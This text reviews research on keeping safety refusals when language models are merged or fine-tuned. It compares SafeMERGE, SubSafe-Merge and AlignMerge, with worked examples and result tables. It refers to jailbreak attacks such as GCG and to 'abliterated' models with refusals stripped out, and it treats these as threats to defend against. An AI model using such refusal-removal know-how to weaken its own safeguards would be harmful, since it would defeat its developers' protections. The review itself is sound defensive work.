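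Developers could also include adaptive attacks in the fitness function, but this would take far more computation. Ma and colleagues used up to 5,000 attack steps per model, so at that rate a search over 1,000 merges would need up to five million. Attacking only the few best merges would take much less computation, but the developer would need to hold back some requests and at least one kind of attack for the final test.

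Rewarding safe answers may also be less effective than protecting the parts of a model that produce them. Liu and colleagues' chat models lost about a quarter of their refusals during self-training. They compared a safety reward with a constraint that kept the internal features that cause refusals close to their original values and let the rest of the model change freely. They report that the constraint preserved more refusals than the reward, with less loss of capability and less computation.

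## Protecting safety in the merge itself

Instead of scoring each merge for safety, developers can limit which weight changes it makes.

### Blending back towards the original

The simplest method blends a safety-trained chat model with a fine-tuned version of it that has lost some of its refusals. The developer adds the fine-tuned model's task vector to the original at a strength λ below 1. This shrinks every change from fine-tuning by the same proportion, so the developer doesn't need to know which changes weakened the refusals, but it also shrinks the changes that taught the model its new skill.

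*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) tested a blend of this kind on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school maths raised its accuracy from 73.8% to 78.2%, but also its share of harmful answers from 11.3% to 28.3%. Blending undid 87% of the rise in harmful answers and kept 74% of the gain in accuracy. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it undid only 56% of the rise and kept only half of the gain.

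### Removing one direction from a task vector

A developer who knows which direction in the weights carries refusals can remove only the movement along it. Suppose a model has two weights, and the safety direction is u = (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1 and points towards more refusals. A parent's task vector is τ = (1, −2). The calculation has three steps:

1. Multiply the matching entries and add the results: 1 × 0.6 + (−2) × 0.8 = −1. The parent moves the model one unit away from refusals.
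2. Find the part of the task vector that lies along the safety direction: −1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.6, −0.8).
3. Subtract that part: (1, −2) − (−0.6, −0.8) = (1.6, −1.2).

The remainder has length 2 and is at right angles to the safety direction, since 1.6 × 0.6 − 1.2 × 0.8 = 0. The removed part made up one fifth of the task vector's squared length, so the overlap with the safety direction was 0.2.

Blending with λ = 0.5 would instead give (0.5, −1), which still moves the model half a unit away from refusals and halves the other movement from 2 to 1. Removing movement along the refusal direction, which is called projection, keeps all of the other movement. But projection only helps if the developer has found the right direction, and it also removes movement towards more refusals.

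### SafeMERGE

SafeMERGE uses a projection to decide which layers of a fine-tuned model need repair, and blends only those layers with the corresponding ones from a "safe" model. It also needs the original chat model and the pre-trained model that the chat model was built from. Djuhera and colleagues made the safe model by fine-tuning versions of the chat model on 100 to 2,500 publicly available safety examples and keeping the one that gave the fewest harmful answers. A developer can reuse the safe model for other tasks.

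For each layer, the method works as follows:

1. Subtract the pre-trained weights from the chat model's weights. The difference, V, contains what chat training changed, including the safety training.
2. Project the layer's fine-tuning update, Δ, onto the directions in V by multiplying it by VVᵀ/‖V‖.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the update and its projection. It is high if the update lies mostly in those directions and low if it lies mostly outside them.
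4. If the similarity is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, replace the update with αΔ + (1 − α)Δₛ, where Δₛ is the safe model's update and α is a number between 0 and 1. Otherwise leave it unchanged.

In the two-weight example, the similarity is 1/√5 = 0.45, so SafeMERGE would blend that layer.

The table shows accuracy, then the percentage of harmful answers to requests from the public DirectHarm collection. SafeInstruct, which adds safety examples to the fine-tuning data, was the strongest competing method overall.

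| Model and task | Original | Fine-tuned | Blend with original | SafeInstruct | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 73.8 / 11.3 | 78.2 / 28.3 | 77.1 / 13.5 | 77.4 / 12.5 | 78.5 / 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 54.6 / 14.2 | 77.0 / 22.1 | 65.7 / 17.7 | 77.8 / 12.5 | 78.4 / 10.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, maths | 22.7 / 5.0 | 27.4 / 27.8 | 25.9 / 9.5 | 26.0 / 7.5 | 27.0 / 7.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, medical | 55.2 / 5.0 | 72.6 / 12.5 | 64.5 / 8.1 | 71.2 / 12.2 | 72.2 / 8.1 |

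SafeMERGE kept nearly all of the new skill, and in two rows the merged model was safer than the original chat model. The extra safety examples probably explain the added safety, since only protecting existing refusals wouldn't be expected to increase them. Scores for general knowledge and following instructions stayed within about half a point of the original model's.

The choice of layers mattered a great deal. When the researchers chose layers by how far the weights had moved instead of by direction, Llama-3.1's maths accuracy fell to 42.1%, well below the original model's, and 17.4% of its answers were still harmful.

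All these safety tests were static. Djuhera and colleagues made the harmful requests directly, without trying jailbreaks. In their main comparison, they also didn't measure how often the models refuse harmless requests, which extra safety training can increase.

The similarity test also can't distinguish updates that oppose the safety direction from updates that support it, because reversing an update reverses its projection too and leaves the similarity unchanged. Djuhera and colleagues write that the test catches opposed updates. But in the two-weight example, the update (−0.6, −0.8) moves the model directly away from refusals and has a similarity of 1, so SafeMERGE would leave it alone. This is probably less of a problem for ordinary fine-tuning, the method's intended use, than for merging parents whose makers deliberately removed refusals.

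### SubSafe-Merge

SubSafe-Merge, which Ma and colleagues proposed alongside their safety benchmark for merged models, applies the projection to the merge itself. It needs no safety data or training. It uses as its reference an "abliterated" copy of the chat model, with weights edited to remove the internal signal that triggers refusals. Many such copies are public.

The method has three steps:

1. Subtract the abliterated copy's weights from the chat model's.
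2. In each layer, find the few directions that account for most of this difference. Together they form the safety subspace.
3. Remove the part of each task vector that lies in the subspace, then add the rest to the chat model at the chosen strength.

To check the subspace, Ma and colleagues removed its main direction from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct itself. The static attack success rate rose from 0.20 to 0.64, while scores on maths and general knowledge fell by only one point each. This is good evidence that the direction affects refusals and little else.

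They then merged Qwen with an uncensored parent by task arithmetic. All merges in the table use λ = 0.6 unless otherwise noted. The static test used 400 requests, and the test with GCG, an adaptive attack, used 50.

| | Static rate | Rate under GCG | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Plain merge | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Plain merge, λ = 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
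| Layer-removal method | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| SubSafe-Merge | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.80 |

On Llama, SubSafe-Merge lowered the static rate from 0.31 to 0.18 and the GCG rate from 0.34 to 0.16. On Mistral, it restored the original static rate of 0.48 but lowered the GCG rate only from 0.68 to 0.66.

The experiment shows that projection can cancel a harmful parent's effect on a merge, but not that it can extract a useful skill from that parent. About 99% of the uncensored parent's task vector, by squared length, lay in the safety subspace, partly because the parent and the reference copy were made with the same abliteration recipe. Removing that part almost returns the merge to the original chat model. The parent also had no extra maths skill to contribute.

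The projection removes almost nothing from ordinary skills. Task vectors for maths, coding, medicine, finance and law each had an overlap of about 0.001 with the subspace. In some other parent models, the harm lies partly or wholly outside the subspace.

| Parent merged into Qwen | Overlap | Static rate, plain merge | Static rate, SubSafe-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored, same recipe as the reference | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
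| Uncensored, different recipe | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 0.034 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Uncensored by further training | 0.001 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

Ma and colleagues surveyed six public uncensored models. Five answered between 42% and 68% of the harmful requests, yet their overlaps ranged from 0.99 down to 0.001, so a developer can't use a low overlap as evidence that a parent is safe. The researchers acknowledge that testing the parent directly is a more sensitive check and that the method can't repair weaknesses already present in the chat model.

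Results from a second attack, which tries six public jailbreak wordings, support that last point. The attack succeeded on 76% of requests to the original Qwen, 72% of those to the plain merge and 76% of those to SubSafe-Merge. The merge had not made Qwen more vulnerable to this attack, so the projection had no damage to undo.

The layer-removal method in the table was meant to represent SafeMERGE, but it works differently. It deletes a layer's update when the update lies mostly inside the safety subspace, whereas SafeMERGE intervenes when the update lies mostly outside it. SafeMERGE also blends the update with a safe model instead of deleting it. Layer removal had a lower rate than SubSafe-Merge under GCG, but this could easily be chance, because their results differed on only 18 of the 50 requests, with 12 favouring layer removal and six favouring SubSafe-Merge.

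### AlignMerge

AlignMerge penalises movement more heavily in the directions that affect safe behaviour most, whereas projection either removes a direction or leaves it alone. Roy and colleagues identify these directions using Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in the weights alters the probabilities a model gives to its outputs. They calculate it on safety prompts and keep the most sensitive directions.

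The method needs an instruction-tuned base, a safety-trained model and one or more experts. It looks for the change δ to the base that minimises

Σₖ wₖ‖δ − τₖ‖² + a‖Pδ‖² + b × (shortfall)²

The first term keeps the merge close to its parents, whose task vectors are τₖ. The weights wₖ are larger for parents with better alignment scores. In the second term, P picks out movement in alignment-sensitive directions. Both terms measure distance with Fisher information, so movement counts for more where it has more effect. The third term, the alignment budget, penalises merges that fall below a minimum alignment score. The coefficients a and b scale the two safety terms.

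The two-weight example shows how the second term works. The parent moved the model by −1 along the safety direction and by 2 at right angles to it. Suppose the first term treats both directions equally, the penalty on the safety direction is 4, and the budget is not exceeded. The best movement x along that direction then minimises

(x + 1)² + 4x²

The minimum is at x = −0.2. AlignMerge would keep a fifth of the harmful movement and all of the other movement.

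The next table gives the percentage of toxic outputs and then the reasoning score. MergeAlign, based on the method of Hammoud and colleagues, was the strongest baseline on safety.

| Model | Safety-trained parent | Plain average | SafeMERGE | MergeAlign | AlignMerge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 6.1 / 69.2 | 22.7 / 78.4 | 11.8 / 77.4 | 10.5 / 78.0 | 8.3 / 79.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.1 / 74.2 | 17.1 / 78.3 | 12.7 / 77.9 | 11.9 / 78.3 | 8.9 / 79.1 |
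| Qwen-2 | 13.5 / 73.5 | 17.8 / 77.4 | 13.1 / 76.9 | 12.4 / 77.2 | 9.3 / 78.1 |
| Phi-3.5 | 12.6 / 73.1 | 16.6 / 77.1 | 12.1 / 76.7 | 11.4 / 77.1 | 8.6 / 77.9 |

AlignMerge's toxicity rate was two to three points lower than MergeAlign's on every model, and its reasoning score was slightly higher. The tests included a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that the researchers did not adapt to each merged model, so they describe their failure rates as lower bounds. The prompts were also mostly in English and limited to a single turn.

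There are reasons to be cautious about the figures. On three of the four models, AlignMerge was less toxic than the safety-trained parent, which is possible but surprising. The paper also gives an average toxicity rate of 23.4% for plain averaging across Mistral, Qwen-2, Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2. The first three had rates of 17 or 18%, so Gemma's would have to be about 42% for the average to be right. The compute estimates are also hard to reconcile. Roy and colleagues put the total at 1.3 to 1.8 times that of a plain merge, but the optimisation alone takes a tenth to a fifth of the compute of a fine-tuning pass, and a plain merge needs no training.

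### Compared with a safety term

The table compares these methods with a safety term in the fitness function, as Hammoud and colleagues used it.

| | Safety data | Work per merge | Reference models | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety term | Harmful questions with stored refusals | Scoring every candidate on them | At least one parent that refuses | Harm the questions don't cover |
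| Blend with original | None | One weighted average | Original chat model | Harmful changes that it shrinks but doesn't remove |
| SafeMERGE | 100 to 2,500 examples, used once | A comparison for each layer and some blending | Chat, pre-trained and safe models | Updates that reverse safety training |
| SubSafe-Merge | None | One projection per task vector | Chat model and an abliterated copy | Harm outside the subspace |
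| AlignMerge | Safety prompts, and examples of safe and unsafe behaviour | A short optimisation run | Instruction-tuned and safety-trained models | Harm its alignment score doesn't detect |

The methods listed as using no safety data still need some for testing, and a developer who chooses λ by measuring refusals also needs it for the merge. But these methods need far fewer safety evaluations than a search that scores every candidate. Hammoud and colleagues' searches needed high-end graphics processors, while SafeMERGE can merge models on an ordinary CPU once the safe model exists.

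Projection would also add very little to the cost of an evolutionary search. With task arithmetic, projecting two task vectors and then combining them gives the same result as combining them first:

λ₁Pτ₁ + λ₂Pτ₂ = P(λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂)

Here P removes the safety subspace, so the developer can project each parent once, before the search starts, and no choice of λ will bring the removed movement back. This doesn't hold for TIES, which sets individual weights to zero based on their size and sign. The developer would have to project again after that step.

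The search could still raise its score through changes outside the protected directions. Suppose the parent uncensored by further training, which had an overlap of 0.001, were also the best at maths. A search that scored only maths would give that parent more weight, and the projection would hardly slow the loss of refusals. A safety term in the score could penalise those merges, provided its questions covered the kind of request the merged models had stopped refusing.

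A search can also weaken the protection if it controls the settings. Lowering SafeMERGE's threshold keeps more of the fine-tuning, which generally helps the task score. A search that could change the threshold and optimized only for that score would tend to lower it until no layers were blended. Developers should therefore fix such settings before the search or include safety in the score.

Roy and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of scoring safety and restricting layers. MergeAlign, which tunes the merge on safety data, was less toxic than SafeMERGE by 0.7 to 1.3 points on all four models in their table. This is weak evidence that scoring safety works better, because the gaps are small and their versions of both methods differ from the originals. Their MergeAlign lacks the expert term, and they describe SafeMERGE as replacing whole layers, whereas the original blends them. Ma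 and colleagues did not compare SubSafe-Merge with methods that use safety data, which they leave to future work.

AlignMerge combines the approaches by restricting movement in sensitive directions and scoring the merged model's alignment. On Llama-3 8B, removing the restriction raised the share of toxic outputs from 8.3% to 14.7%, slightly more than removing the score did. If these figures are reliable, each part prevents some toxic outputs that the other misses. But AlignMerge optimises a single merge, so the experiment doesn't test how well the combination would work in an evolutionary search over hundreds of candidates.
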